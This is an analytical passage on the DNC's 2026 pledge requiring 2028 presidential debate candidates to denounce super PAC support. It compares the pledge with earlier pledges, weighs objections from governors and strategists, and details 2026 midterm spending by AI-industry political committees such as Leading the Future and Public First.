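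The committee planned to put the policy to a vote in September 2025. It is unclear whether the party adopted it, but it doesn't appear to have been in force in 2026. A compulsory policy would have required every Democrat in the state's primaries to make a similar promise, but Catch Fire Movement's *Candidates who signed the People's Pledge* lists only four signers nationally and one from Arizona, Kai Newkirk. Newkirk, who ran for Congress that year, co-chairs the state party's Progressive Council and sat on the drafting committee.

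Outside groups still spent money in Arizona. Six days before the state's primaries on 21 July (Miller, 2026, *Arizona primaries set the stage for contested fall races*), Lacy (2026) reported in *Democrats Are Desperate to Flip an Arizona House Seat* that three of the super PACs spending there had ties to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, though they favoured different candidates.

North Carolina's Democrats had also passed a resolution against big money. The American Prospect (2026) reported that in their March 2026 primary, Representative Valerie Foushee won renomination by one point with the help of millions of dollars in outside ads. Her progressive opponent, Nida Allam, also had super PAC support, including more than $1 million from one group. The resolution, which imposed no duties on candidates, apparently changed very little.

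The same article describes a dispute in New York, where Brad Lander challenged Representative Dan Goldman to sign a People's Pledge with penalties of 50% or 75%, depending on the type of group. Goldman refused but offered to end negative messaging and "publicly denounce super PAC spending". The Prospect dismissed the offer because it put no campaign money at stake. Eight months later, the DNC chose denunciation as the remedy in its own pledge.

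### The designs compared

| Design | Who agrees | What triggers a duty | What it costs the candidate | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Warren, 2012 | Both candidates, by choice | An outside ad on television, radio or online that helps the candidate | Half the cost of the ad | The opponent and the press |
| Massachusetts Fifth District, 2013 | Five primary candidates, by choice | An outside ad that helps the candidate | A payment to charity, or a 24-hour website notice if a group with no endorsed candidate attacks a rival | The opponents and the press |
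| Presidential disavowals, 2020 | Each candidate alone | The candidate's own promise | Bad publicity for going back on it | Nobody |
| Arizona's proposal, 2025 | Every Democratic primary candidate, under threat of party penalties | Outside spending above a threshold that relies on large donors | The full amount spent | Five elected party trustees |
| The DNC's pledge, 2026 | Every candidate who wants to debate | A reported ad by a super PAC or 501(c)(4) | One statement per group | The DNC, after a rival's complaint |

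The DNC's pledge gives candidates a much stronger reason to sign than the voluntary agreements did, because a presidential candidate who refuses will miss the debates. Pallone's opponents could ignore him without giving anything up. The pledge also covers mail, which the 2012 agreement left out, and has the DNC rule on disputes like those Brown and Warren had to settle in public.

But the DNC left out the payment, which was the main reason for a supportive group to stay away in 2012. Each $1 million ad for Brown would have cost his campaign $500,000. Under the DNC's pledge, a candidate has to make a statement after the first ad but doesn't have to do anything more after a second. In 2013, Pam Wilmot, who ran Common Cause Massachusetts, told the *Globe* that candidates could too easily disavow an outside group's attacks on an opponent and still benefit from them.

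The DNC's pledge also covers fewer kinds of spender than the 2012 agreement, which applied to individuals, corporations and every type of 501(c) organisation. Brown's larger payment was for ads by a trade association, a type of group the DNC exempts.

Leaving out the payment has some advantages. Sham ads are much less dangerous when the target only has to denounce them, which most candidates would gladly do. A payment would also be very hard to apply to attacks in a field of a dozen or more, as the five candidates in the Fifth District discovered. Their website notice is the closest precedent for the DNC's denunciation, and Sitaraman's criticism applies to both. When every rival has to publish the same statement, voters can't tell whom the attack was meant to help, so no candidate suffers much for it.

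This record suggests that nearly every serious candidate will sign, and that most of the outside money will be spent anyway. Some donors may hold back at first to avoid embarrassing a candidate known for opposing big money, as Warren was. They are likely to be less willing to wait if that candidate is running out of money before an important state votes, which is when Biden and Warren dropped their opposition to outside money. Donors can also get around a candidate who sincerely refuses their help. According to the Prospect, when Denise Powell rejected a pro-Israel group's support in a 2026 House race in Nebraska, the group transferred its ad buy to another organisation.

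The DNC's procedure might do little about a late rush of money, as Persist PAC's spending shows. The group's ads began around 19 February 2020, six days before the next debate. If the reporting deadline for that debate had already passed, Warren would not have owed a statement until the 15 March debate. By then the group had spent its $15 million and she had been out of the race for ten days.

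## What prospective candidates object to and how the DNC answers

Most of the people who object to the pledge run campaigns or may soon run for president themselves. Some think it would hurt any candidate with rich enemies, and governors think it would hurt them more than members of Congress. These are all predictions, since the first debate was still six months away as of 6 December 2026, and no leading contender appears to have refused to sign.

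### Flaherty's and Emanuel's warnings

Rob Flaherty, a deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, warned that hostile groups could outgun a candidate who keeps to the pledge. Rahm Emanuel, the former Chicago mayor and White House chief of staff, is among the Democrats who doubt that candidates can safely disown super PACs when nothing stops such groups from attacking them, according to *Democrats Worried DNC's Super PAC Pledge Could Leave Candidates Defenseless* (Chastain, 2026).

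"Defenseless" is an exaggeration. A super PAC can keep supporting Senator Brandt after she denounces it, and her campaign can answer attacks. She can also report an attack, and every rival who has signed the pledge must then denounce it.

Still, the pledge probably puts more pressure on a candidate's supporters than on her opponents. Suppose one super PAC plans to spend $20 million supporting Brandt and another plans to spend $20 million attacking her. Some of the supportive donors hold back $5 million to avoid embarrassing her. The hostile group backs no candidate it could embarrass, so it spends the full amount. Brandt ends up $5 million worse off than she would have been without the pledge. The most exposed candidates are those an industry wants to defeat regardless of who wins instead.

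How much she loses depends on how many donors the pledge deters. Earlier pledges without a financial penalty deterred few donors for long, so she would probably lose little. It is hard to argue both that the pledge will change nothing and that it will leave candidates outspent.

Flaherty also thinks the pledge gives an edge to candidates who can pay for their own campaigns. He is right that it doesn't limit their spending, since candidates don't have to denounce ads their own campaigns buy. JB Pritzker, the billionaire governor of Illinois, spent more than $300 million of his own money on his first two races for governor. If he ran for president, he could do without a super PAC, while a less wealthy rival would have to disown hers.

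But rich candidates already had this advantage, and the pledge adds only embarrassment for their rivals. Nor is the advantage decisive: Michael Bloomberg spent $1 billion in 2020 and won a single contest, in American Samoa. It is fair to criticize the DNC for not asking self-funders to limit their spending too, as the Arizona committee proposed.

Flaherty also objects that the nominee would have to take back a denunciation in the general election. Brandt might denounce a super PAC in 2027 and want its help a year later against the Republican, who could then replay her denunciation.

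Groups can avoid this problem by staying out of the primary, because candidates have to denounce only those that advertise in it. For groups that do advertise, the problem depends largely on the wording of the denunciation, which the DNC hasn't published. Brandt has nothing to retract if the statement condemns only a group's spending in the primary, but Flaherty has a good point if it condemns super PACs in general. The DNC could solve most of the problem by choosing the narrower wording.

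Anonymous advisers have called the rule naive and unenforceable. Tharp (2026) makes a milder complaint in *With 2028 debates announcement, DNC leans into performative politics, offers little details*. He credits DNC officials with good intentions but thinks they don't understand how outside groups now operate, and he expects "a bit of a mess" once candidates, donors and consultants start testing the rules. Tharp describes himself as a longtime detractor of Ken Martin, the DNC's chair, but many of the pledge's gaps are plain from its text. The strategist James Carville also thinks the party is making the wrong move (Ornedo, 2026, *James Carville Warns Dems Their Debate Rules Could Backfire*).

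The criticism that the pledge is unenforceable is mostly wrong about the duty to denounce, because the DNC can easily check whether a candidate has signed the pledge and completed a statement, and can keep her off the stage if she hasn't. The criticism is stronger for the ban on asking outside groups to spend, since a private request may leave no evidence. Whether the DNC was naive depends on what it expected, and Martin presumably didn't expect the pledge to make the money disappear, since he called it imperfect on the record.

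### Why governors object

Andy Beshear, the governor of Kentucky, is weighing a run for president. Until 5 December he also chaired the Democratic Governors Association (DGA), which works to elect Democratic governors. In a POLITICO interview published that day, he said the party needed, at the very least, "a change in this policy," and that without one he didn't expect many of the governors who enter the race to sign the pledge. The DGA said the rules undercut governors in favour of Washington insiders and candidates with federal accounts. Katie Hobbs, the Arizona governor who succeeded Beshear as chair, told POLITICO that governors were entering the field at a disadvantage. Hornedo's essay on the dispute includes all three statements.

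The governors had some political strength when they complained. Rouhandeh (2026) reports in *Andy Beshear on what Democratic governor wins mean for 2028* that Democrats won a majority of governorships in the midterms for the first time since 2010. Beshear told Rouhandeh that the party wouldn't have a "brand problem" if it made governors its face. He was speaking for the DGA's members, but he also stood to gain personally.

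Their complaint rests on a difference in federal law. A senator or House member already has a campaign committee registered with the FEC and can transfer its balance to her presidential campaign if she runs. The law doesn't cap the total transferred, but the money has to comply with federal contribution limits, and she can't be actively seeking two federal offices at the time of the transfer.

A governor raises money for state races under state law, which in many states allows gifts that federal law forbids, such as large corporate cheques. Federal rules therefore ban any transfer from a state campaign to a federal one, even if federal law would have allowed every gift in the account. The state campaign can refund its donors, and the presidential campaign can ask them to give again within the federal limits. But the presidential campaign has to pay for that appeal, and the donors may not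 give again.

Governors can also set up federal leadership PACs, which politicians use to support allies and build a fundraising operation. Beshear's PAC was spending $2 million on Democratic candidates before the midterms, with a clear focus on governor races and the early 2028 primary states, according to *Beshear PAC spending big to swing governor races, early presidential primary states* (Sonka, 2026). That may have won him useful allies in those states, but leadership PAC money can't legally be used to pay for a presidential campaign.

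A few members of Congress could bring millions of dollars to a presidential race, according to POLITICO figures that Hornedo cites. Senator Mark Kelly had more than $26 million at the end of September, and Senator Cory Booker reported about $23 million in mid-November. Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna each had more than $16 million. A governor would need nearly 6,600 donors giving the $3,500 primary maximum to match Booker's balance.

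Members of Congress used such transfers in the last open primary. Bernie Sanders started his 2019 campaign with about $12.7 million left over from his Senate account and his previous presidential run. Elizabeth Warren transferred about $10.4 million and Kirsten Gillibrand about $9.6 million.

The money is a large head start, but it doesn't decide the race. Gillibrand dropped out before any state had voted. Pete Buttigieg, then a mayor with no congressional account to draw on, narrowly won the most delegates in Iowa. Most members of Congress have nothing close to these sums, so the DGA's complaint applies to only a handful of rivals.

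Hornedo replies to the governors that the pledge didn't create this gap. The gap existed before the DNC published its rules and would remain if the DNC withdrew them, because the pledge doesn't affect money a candidate already has when entering the race. That is true, but it slightly understates the governors' case, because the pledge does affect what a governor can do to catch up.

Suppose Brandt and Governor Adler each have $20 million left, Brandt in her Senate account and Adler in her state account. Brandt can transfer the money to her presidential campaign and buy ads that nobody has to denounce. Adler can't transfer hers to her campaign. She might hope that it reaches a supportive super PAC, as money from Ron DeSantis's former state committee did in 2023, although a watchdog group challenged that transfer as illegal. If the super PAC buys the same ads and a rival reports them, Adler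 has to denounce them.

So the pledge does favour Brandt slightly here. Adler has to make only one statement, however much the super PAC spends. The federal ban on transfers hurts her far more, and the DNC can't change it.

### The change Beshear proposed

Beshear proposed an exception to the pledge's ban on joint fundraising that would let each candidate raise money with one state party. According to Hornedo, POLITICO described joint fundraising with state parties as an uncommon practice that the Supreme Court's June ruling in *NRSC v. FEC* had opened up as a way around contribution limits.

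Suppose Adler forms an agreement with her state party, and 1,000 donors each give the maximum of $3,500 to her primary campaign and $10,000 to the party. Of the $13.5 million raised, her campaign receives $3.5 million, which the donors could have given her without the agreement. The party receives $10 million but can give her primary campaign only $5,000 of it.

Adler would gain more from sharing the fundraising costs. If the joint committee spent $1 million on online appeals featuring her, the party would pay about $740,000, in line with its share of the money raised. Those appeals would also introduce her to voters. That would help a governor few people have heard of, though it is worth far less than Booker's $23 million. The party could save the rest of its share for the general election, where it would help Adler only if she won the nomination.

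The proposal has a more basic weakness as a remedy for governors. It would apply to every candidate, so Brandt could also form an agreement with a state party and still transfer her Senate money. The DNC could address the gap more directly by reserving the exception for candidates without a federal account, or by limiting how much old federal money a candidate may bring into the race. Members of Congress who plan to run would surely resist both.

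It would also weaken the pledge's other purpose, keeping party committees neutral. In the 2016 primary, Hillary Clinton had a joint fund with the DNC and more than 30 state parties, and Sanders's supporters complained that it compromised the party. A single agreement per candidate would be a much smaller problem. But if candidates could choose any state, some would choose one that votes early, giving that state's party a financial interest in one contender. Restricting candidates to their home states would avoid most of this.

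The two sides describe the talks differently. Beshear spoke of "active negotiations" and said he had discussed the pledge with Martin and the party recognised there was a problem. An unnamed DNC official acknowledged to POLITICO that campaigns had raised concerns but insisted that the rules were final. Each had a reason to put it that way, because other governors may be more inclined to delay signing if they think the rules could change. As of 6 December the DNC had announced no change.

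Beshear's prediction was about other governors and doesn't commit him to anything. He hasn't said that he will refuse to sign or suggested skipping the official debates. The prediction also works as a bargaining position, because a group of absent governors would embarrass the DNC much more than one would.

### What supporters want from the pledge

Supporters mostly see the pledge as a beginning. In statements the DNC collected, Sanders called it a "major step forward". He wants it extended to Senate and House races, which would need a different penalty because the DNC doesn't run those debates. Warren hoped candidates would "not just take this pledge, but embrace it". Representatives Greg Casar, Maxwell Frost and Pramila Jayapal, who co-chair the Congressional Progressive Caucus's PAC, urged all 2028 candidates to sign and said Congress must ban super PACs.

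Representative Jason Crow said the pledge "increases transparency". The DNC's public tracker will do that to a limited extent by showing which groups rivals have reported. But the pledge doesn't require groups to name their donors, so voters will still have to find out elsewhere who paid for an ad.

Tiffany Muller, the president of End Citizens United, was more careful. She welcomed the DNC's "discouraging" of dark money groups and super PACs and said voters would be watching whether candidates' actions matched their words. That test is the sensible one for a candidate who makes the required statement while her former aides run the super PAC supporting her.

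Sanders's old group, Our Revolution, said on the day of the announcement that it would hold all the 2028 candidates to their promise and keep a public record of which ones object to super PAC support and which say nothing (Our Revolution, 2026). This could fill a gap in the DNC's procedure, which lets only campaigns report an ad. If rivals agreed not to report one another's supporters, Our Revolution could still publish what those supporters were doing. It could also keep asking about a group that a candidate had denounced once, after her duty to the DNC had ended.

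It isn't neutral, though, because the pledge covers its own ads too. Its tracker will be more useful if it holds the candidates it likes to the same standard as the others.

The DNC described its endorsements as coming from "every wing" of the party. Of the ten people it quoted, eight are sitting members of Congress and none is a governor. At least six of the eight belong to the party's left, but Crow and Senator Andy Kim don't. Jaime Harrison, Martin's predecessor, predicted that the debate framework would "level the playing field", and less than two weeks later Hobbs used the same image to complain about the framework.

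### Whether the rule favours progressives

Rahmanan argues that the progressive left has "effectively seized control" of the party's presidential rulebook. Candidates who already oppose super PACs can comply without changing their public position, while others have to adopt that position or risk missing the debates. She thinks this could be awkward for Gavin Newsom, Josh Shapiro and Buttigieg. *What are Democrats planning for their 2028 primaries?* (Klawans, 2026) also quotes CNN calling the rejection of this money a "win for progressives".

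This is fair as an account of whose idea prevailed. Progressives had asked the DNC for years to act against super PACs, and its debate rules now include part of their position. But they had asked for a ban, and the DNC gave them a statement that candidates can make while still benefiting from the money. If progressives had controlled the rules, they would probably have included a financial penalty, like the one they support in the People's Pledge.

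The rule is much less certain to win votes for progressive candidates. If it drove out a lot of outside money, it would help candidates who raise large sums from small donors, which progressives such as Sanders have been very good at. If the money stays, the rule changes little except what candidates have to say about it. Newsom, for example, would have to make an awkward statement, but his supporters could keep advertising.

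The rule could even be harder on a progressive with outside help than on a moderate. A moderate who had never made much of the issue could complete the form and move on. Warren made opposition to super PACs part of her 2020 campaign, so the contradiction was much more obvious when one appeared for her. A progressive in the same position in 2028 would have to denounce the group, and rivals would quickly question whether she meant it.

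The governors' complaint doesn't follow the party's ideological divide either. Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna are progressives with large federal accounts, but Kelly and Booker, who aren't on the party's left, have larger ones. A progressive governor would have the same trouble as a moderate one. The pledge therefore looks like a political victory for progressives that gives their candidates at most a small advantage in the race.

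Rahmanan's point about neutrality is harder to dismiss. The DNC is supposed to treat candidates alike, and it now requires all of them to condemn a type of spending that some may think is legitimate. Those candidates would have to say something they don't believe or give up the debates. Parties require some shared commitments, and the full DNC voted in 2025 to work against unlimited corporate and dark money. That makes the requirement easier to defend, though the vote didn't make opposition to every super PAC a condition for debating.

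### If leading candidates refuse to sign

A candidate who refused the pledge alone would have a hard time unless she was already very well known. The debates would go on without her, so she would lose the free exposure, and her rivals would ask which donors she was protecting. Governors have the strongest complaint about the pledge, but most are little known outside their own states, so many of them also need the debates most.

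A refusal by several leading candidates would be different, because the DNC's ban on rival debates deters only candidates who still hope to appear on its stage. Three front-runners who refused the pledge could accept a television network's invitation to debate one another, and viewers might well prefer that to an official debate among candidates polling at 3%. The remaining candidates would then have to choose between the official debate and the one with the bigger audience.

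*The DNC Just Showed How Little Power It Has* (Cillizza, 2026) raises this danger by asking what happens when the party's biggest names decide to break the rules. Cillizza thinks the announcement showed that the DNC is nearly irrelevant. It is much too early to conclude that, since nobody has yet broken the rules, but he is right that the DNC's power depends on the leading candidates wanting to attend its debates.

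The Republican National Committee set a similar condition in 2023, when it required candidates to promise to support the eventual nominee before they could debate. Donald Trump refused to sign, skipped every debate and won the nomination easily. Chris Christie, who had made opposing Trump the point of his campaign, signed and said he would take the promise as seriously as Trump had taken a similar one in 2016. The candidates who signed lacked the large lead that let Trump stay away. The Democratic field for 2028 is wide open, so most contenders are likely to behave more like Christie.

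Prospective Democratic candidates have already threatened to skip debates once, because of the proposed start date. The DNC considered April or May 2027, which some campaigns and television networks supported. At least three potential campaigns said they wouldn't take part so early, according to *Dems to open 2028 primary debates in June after pushback* (Merica and Arnsdorf, 2026). The DNC settled on June. It could give way without appearing to retreat because it hadn't announced the earlier dates, and a later start was easy to grant because it treated every campaign alike.

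The pledge would be harder to change because the DNC has published it, Sanders and Warren have praised it, and Our Revolution has promised to watch for backsliding. If Martin dropped the duty to denounce super PACs, he would lose the supporters he had just won. Beshear asked for a smaller change, an exception for one joint fundraising agreement. That would leave the duty in place, and the DNC could present it as help for state parties. If enough governors held out, the exception would be the easiest concession for Martin to make. It would give the governors a reason to sign but do little about the federal accounts they had complained about.

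## The AI committees, their donors and their 2026 spending

Alex Bores is a recent example of the candidates with rich enemies whom Flaherty and Emanuel worried about. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written a state law regulating AI, ran in a Democratic primary for the US House in 2026. One network of AI committees spent about $8 million against him, and a rival network spent at least $13 million supporting him.

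Leading the Future, the network that opposed Bores, wants lighter regulation of AI, while Public First, which supported him, wants stricter regulation. Meta funds a separate set of committees for state elections.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC formed on 15 August 2025, funds other super PACs that buy the ads. Among these, Think Big works in Democratic races and American Mission supports Republicans. In a complaint to the FEC, Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, quotes nearly identical mission statements from their websites, in which each group promises to back its party's candidates who champion "a pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and to oppose those who don't. Leading the Future also funds American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor. In mid-October 2026 the network's newest super PAC, Building the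 Future, began running ads for candidates who favour data centres, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

The network also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI. When the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it would run issue ads promoting the industry's agenda, mainly federal rather than state regulation. The group's director, Nathan Leamer, oversaw a $10 million ad campaign for preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. The group has also reportedly paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry.

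A federal law could in principle be strict. But if Congress overrode state AI laws before agreeing on strong rules of its own, AI companies would face fewer rules than they do now.

Nearly all of Leading the Future's money came from two sources. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI, and its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million in August 2025 and another $25 million in early 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC, shows $50.1 million in donations for 2025. Transformer's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker built on FEC data, lists a total of $75.5 million raised by 31 March 2026, including interest.

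Journalists often link the network to OpenAI because of Brockman. Obsolete reported that OpenAI denies any corporate link to the super PAC or its nonprofit, Build American AI, and says it has given them no money or other help. The filings are consistent with OpenAI's denial because the Brockmans gave as individuals, but the nonprofit's donors aren't public.

Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the consultancy Targeted Victory, runs the Leading the Future network with Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake. The network copied Fairshake's 2024 election strategy of building a very large fund and using it to reward allies and punish opponents in both parties.

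### Public First

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), heads the Public First network and funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, works in Democratic races. Defending Our Values, led by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, works in Republican races. The third, a bipartisan super PAC also called Public First, has mostly passed its money to the other two.

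The network launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter its influence, and it calls for AI safety rules. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million by the end of June 2026 and gave another $20 million in July.

Most of the nonprofit's other donors are unknown. It had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Citation Needed's *Public First* describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder. Anthropic may be the largest single donor, but its $40 million is at most about 40% of what the nonprofit has raised. Some of the anonymous money could also come from Anthropic's founders and staff.

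By 22 October, Anthropic employees had also personally given $3.15 million to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and nearly as much from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff. A few donors work for other AI companies, including Todor Markov of Meta's Superintelligence Labs, who gave $50,000 to each of the two party-specific super PACs.

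According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) analysis for The Intercept, Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. Public First Action can easily keep to that condition, because by the autumn it had sent its super PACs about $24 million, much less than it had raised from other donors. But a restricted gift can still help with elections indirectly, by paying for the nonprofit's other work and leaving more unrestricted money for super PACs.

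The filings show less about the original donors to Public First's super PACs than about those to Leading the Future's. Public First Action supplied $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by 30 September, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*. It supplied about 94% of the Republican arm's money, based on the figures in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. Leading the Future's super PACs name the people behind almost all of their money but disclose much less about whom they pay.

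Both networks' donors have a financial interest in the policies they support. Andreessen Horowitz would probably profit if the companies it has invested in faced fewer rules. Critics of Anthropic suggest it is pushing rules that would benefit its own business. Those interests don't show that either side is insincere, but they are a reason not to treat one network as representing the industry and the other as representing the public.

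### Meta's committees

Meta has put much more money into its committees than they have spent. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, listed four of them in June 2026. Forge the Future works in Texas and supports Republicans, while Making Our Tomorrow works in Illinois and supports Democrats. By the tracker's count, the committees had spent $1.9 million. The other two, American Tech Excellence (with $45 million) and META California (with $20 million), were dormant.

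Most of the spending was in Texas. A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on the state's primaries, including races for comptroller and the legislature, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Meta owns data centre campuses in Texas, where officials have clashed over whether to regulate such sites. The company has also complained about inconsistent state rules on AI, so its aims are close to Leading the Future's. But it has tried to elect friendly state politicians, while Leading the Future has concentrated on Congress.

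The table lists the main committees. For super PACs that buy ads, the sums are independent expenditures.

| Committee | Legal form | Where it works | Money and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future network** | | | |
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Funds the network's other committees | $75.5 million raised by 31 March 2026 |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Democratic races | $18.8 million spent, as of 1 December |
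| American Mission | Super PAC | Republican races | $16.3 million spent, as of 6 December |
| Building the Future | Super PAC | A Republican Senate campaign | $2.5 million spent, as of 1 December |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Issue campaigns | Not disclosed |
| **Public First network** | | | |
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) | Funds the network's super PACs | More than $80 million raised by 30 June |
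| Public First | Super PAC | Passes money to the party arms | $4.4 million paid out, as of 2 November |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | Democratic races | $18.5 million spent, as of 1 December |
| Defending Our Values | Super PAC | Republican races | $7.9 million spent, as of 1 December |
| **Meta** | | | |
| Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow | State committees | Texas and Illinois | $1.9 million spent by June |
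| American Tech Excellence and META California | State committees | Dormant in June | $65 million between them |

The totals dated December include late reports of spending before the election on 3 November.

### How much the donors gave

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a Campaign Legal Center study published on 29 September, found that before the midterms, super PACs and dark money groups tied to the industry had received more than $180 million from AI companies, their executives and investors. The total includes donors on both sides of the argument over regulation, and Anthropic is one of the companies the study names.

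The figure counts gifts, so it is much higher than any total for election ads. Some of the money had not yet been spent, and the nonprofits could spend theirs on issue ads or other work. The definition leaves out lobbying and the industry's donations to Trump's inauguration, which the study discusses separately.

The $180 million may also be too high. Campaign Legal Center's May complaint to the FEC listed Andreessen and Horowitz as giving Leading the Future $25 million each and their firm another $50 million. Adding the gifts from the Brockmans and Perplexity brings the total to about $125 million. But Leading the Future's report for 2025 shows one gift of $25 million from the firm, followed by two entries that attribute half of it to each founder. The $50.1 million total for the year includes that money only once.

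The $75.5 million total raised by the end of March is only possible if the same is true of the 2026 gift. So the firm and its founders gave a total of $50 million, and the complaint counted it twice. If the September study used the same list, its figure is about $50 million too high. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) also reports $125 million for these donors.

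Campaign Legal Center also names OpenAI as a donor, but OpenAI denies funding Leading the Future or its nonprofit. Both could be right if OpenAI gave to another group.

The networks' own announcements are also hard to check. In April 2026 Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported. That is nearly twice what the main super PAC had reported to the FEC. The rest may be in the nonprofit or state committees, or may have been promised but not yet paid. Public First Action's $80 million is also self-reported, and its super PACs' reports show only the part they receive.

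### Heavy spending in the primaries, much less afterwards

AI super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by 22 June 2026, according to a count by the nonprofit OpenSecrets reported in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Sledge later counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two main networks, most of it in races where the outcome was in doubt.

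Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October. Public First had spent nothing on them until a few days earlier and had spent $1.1 million by that morning. On these figures, about 86% of the two networks' spending on candidates had gone to primaries.

Much of the rest went to candidates who were almost certain to win. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent roughly $2.3 million on such races, all of it to support Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican with a serious Democratic challenger. The network's total for Graham eventually reached $5.2 million, though some of that may have been for her primary.

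Leading the Future held back despite having $34 million in cash across its network in its latest reports before the election. In July its spokesman told Axios that its resources would let it keep building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might still be to come.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. That is plausible and would explain why the money went unspent. But a network that wants allies in both parties also has a reason to prefer primaries. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and the network can support a Democrat there without angering the Republicans it needs. In a close general election,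 it has to help one party at the other's expense.

A spokesman for Public First gave another explanation, saying that Leading the Future's "biggest backers are walking away". The filings offer some support, since they show no large gift to the main super PAC after February. But the spokesman worked for a rival, and a group that already has more money than it can spend doesn't need new donations.

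By 6 December the filings showed that Leading the Future's network had spent $37.6 million on 50 races. Half went to supporting Republicans, 28% to supporting Democrats and 22% to opposing one Democrat, Bores. None went to opposing Republicans. Public First's network had spent $23.3 million on 14 races by 22 October, about two thirds of it supporting Democrats and most of the rest supporting Republicans.

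Think Big, one of the two Democratic arms, supported 16 Democrats, usually with $300,000 to $1.4 million each, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. Many were sitting members of Congress, such as Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle of New York. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the other arm, spent about four fifths of its money on Bores. It spent its next largest sum, $1.6 million, supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina.

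Most candidates the networks supported won their primaries. This is weak evidence of the networks' influence, because incumbents rarely lose primaries and a committee can improve its record by backing favourites. Think Big gave Jesse Jackson Jr. more help than it gave any other candidate, and he lost in Illinois.

The money may matter even when it doesn't change who wins. House Democrats set up a five-person commission in December 2025 to develop the party's AI policy. In *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*, Goldstein (2026) found that the commission's members had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. Goldstein thinks the spending was meant to shape the party's response to AI. Some donors may instead have supported members who already agreed with them, and the totals don't show which motive applied.

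### The Bores race

Bores ran in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, and lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June. Sledge counted $21.3 million that the two networks spent for or against him, about 42% of their primary spending. Think Big did all the spending against him, and Jobs and Democracy PAC did all the spending for him.

| Tracker | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
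|---|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed | $8.2 million | $13.2 million | $21.4 million |
| Transformer | $8.2 million | $15.0 million | $23.2 million |

Citation Needed's figures fit Sledge's total better. The trackers' figures differ only on the spending for Bores, perhaps because the trackers handle overlapping reports differently. Committees report large ad purchases to the FEC within a day or two and then list them again in their regular reports, so a tracker can easily count the same purchase twice. On either count, considerably more AI money went to supporting Bores than to opposing him.

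Leading the Future's side had spent more than $2.4 million on ads attacking Bores by early May. About 70% of its spending came after that, in the last weeks of the race. Jobs and Democracy PAC also added money late, with another $1.36 million in support of Bores recorded in a 22 June update to the tracker that lists Meta's committees.

The result doesn't show that Think Big's ads beat Bores, or that they had no effect. The side that spent more lost, Lasher had strengths of his own, and voters had plenty of reasons unrelated to AI to choose between the two candidates. Nobody knows how Bores would have done without the attacks or without the money that answered them. He said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

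Even so, a state legislator who is thinking about writing an AI bill could learn from the race that the bill might bring $8 million of attack ads in a later campaign, and that a rival network might spend even more in the legislator's defence.

### The Delaware companies

Think Big and American Mission have paid most of their money to two companies, Lantern Production Consultants LLC and Summit Ridge Media Group LLC respectively. Nobody outside the network seems to have hired either company. Both were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses.

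By late October 2026, Think Big had paid Lantern $21.3 million, and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million since December 2025. The payments covered television and digital ads, polling, research, text messages and consulting.

A super PAC has to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. When Think Big pays Lantern for a television ad, it reports the payment to Lantern. If Lantern then pays a production company and a media buyer, their names don't appear in the FEC's records.

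Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint about these payments on 5 May, when they totaled about $10.6 million. The complaint alleges that the two companies are shells that exist to hide the real recipients, and that the super PACs broke the law by not naming those recipients.

Using a contractor that hires other firms is normal and usually legal. In a 1983 opinion about Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC decided that a committee didn't have to list its media firm's subcontractors because the firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge don't meet those conditions. Neither has a website, and the only other client the group could find for either was American Mission Florida, which is part of the same network.

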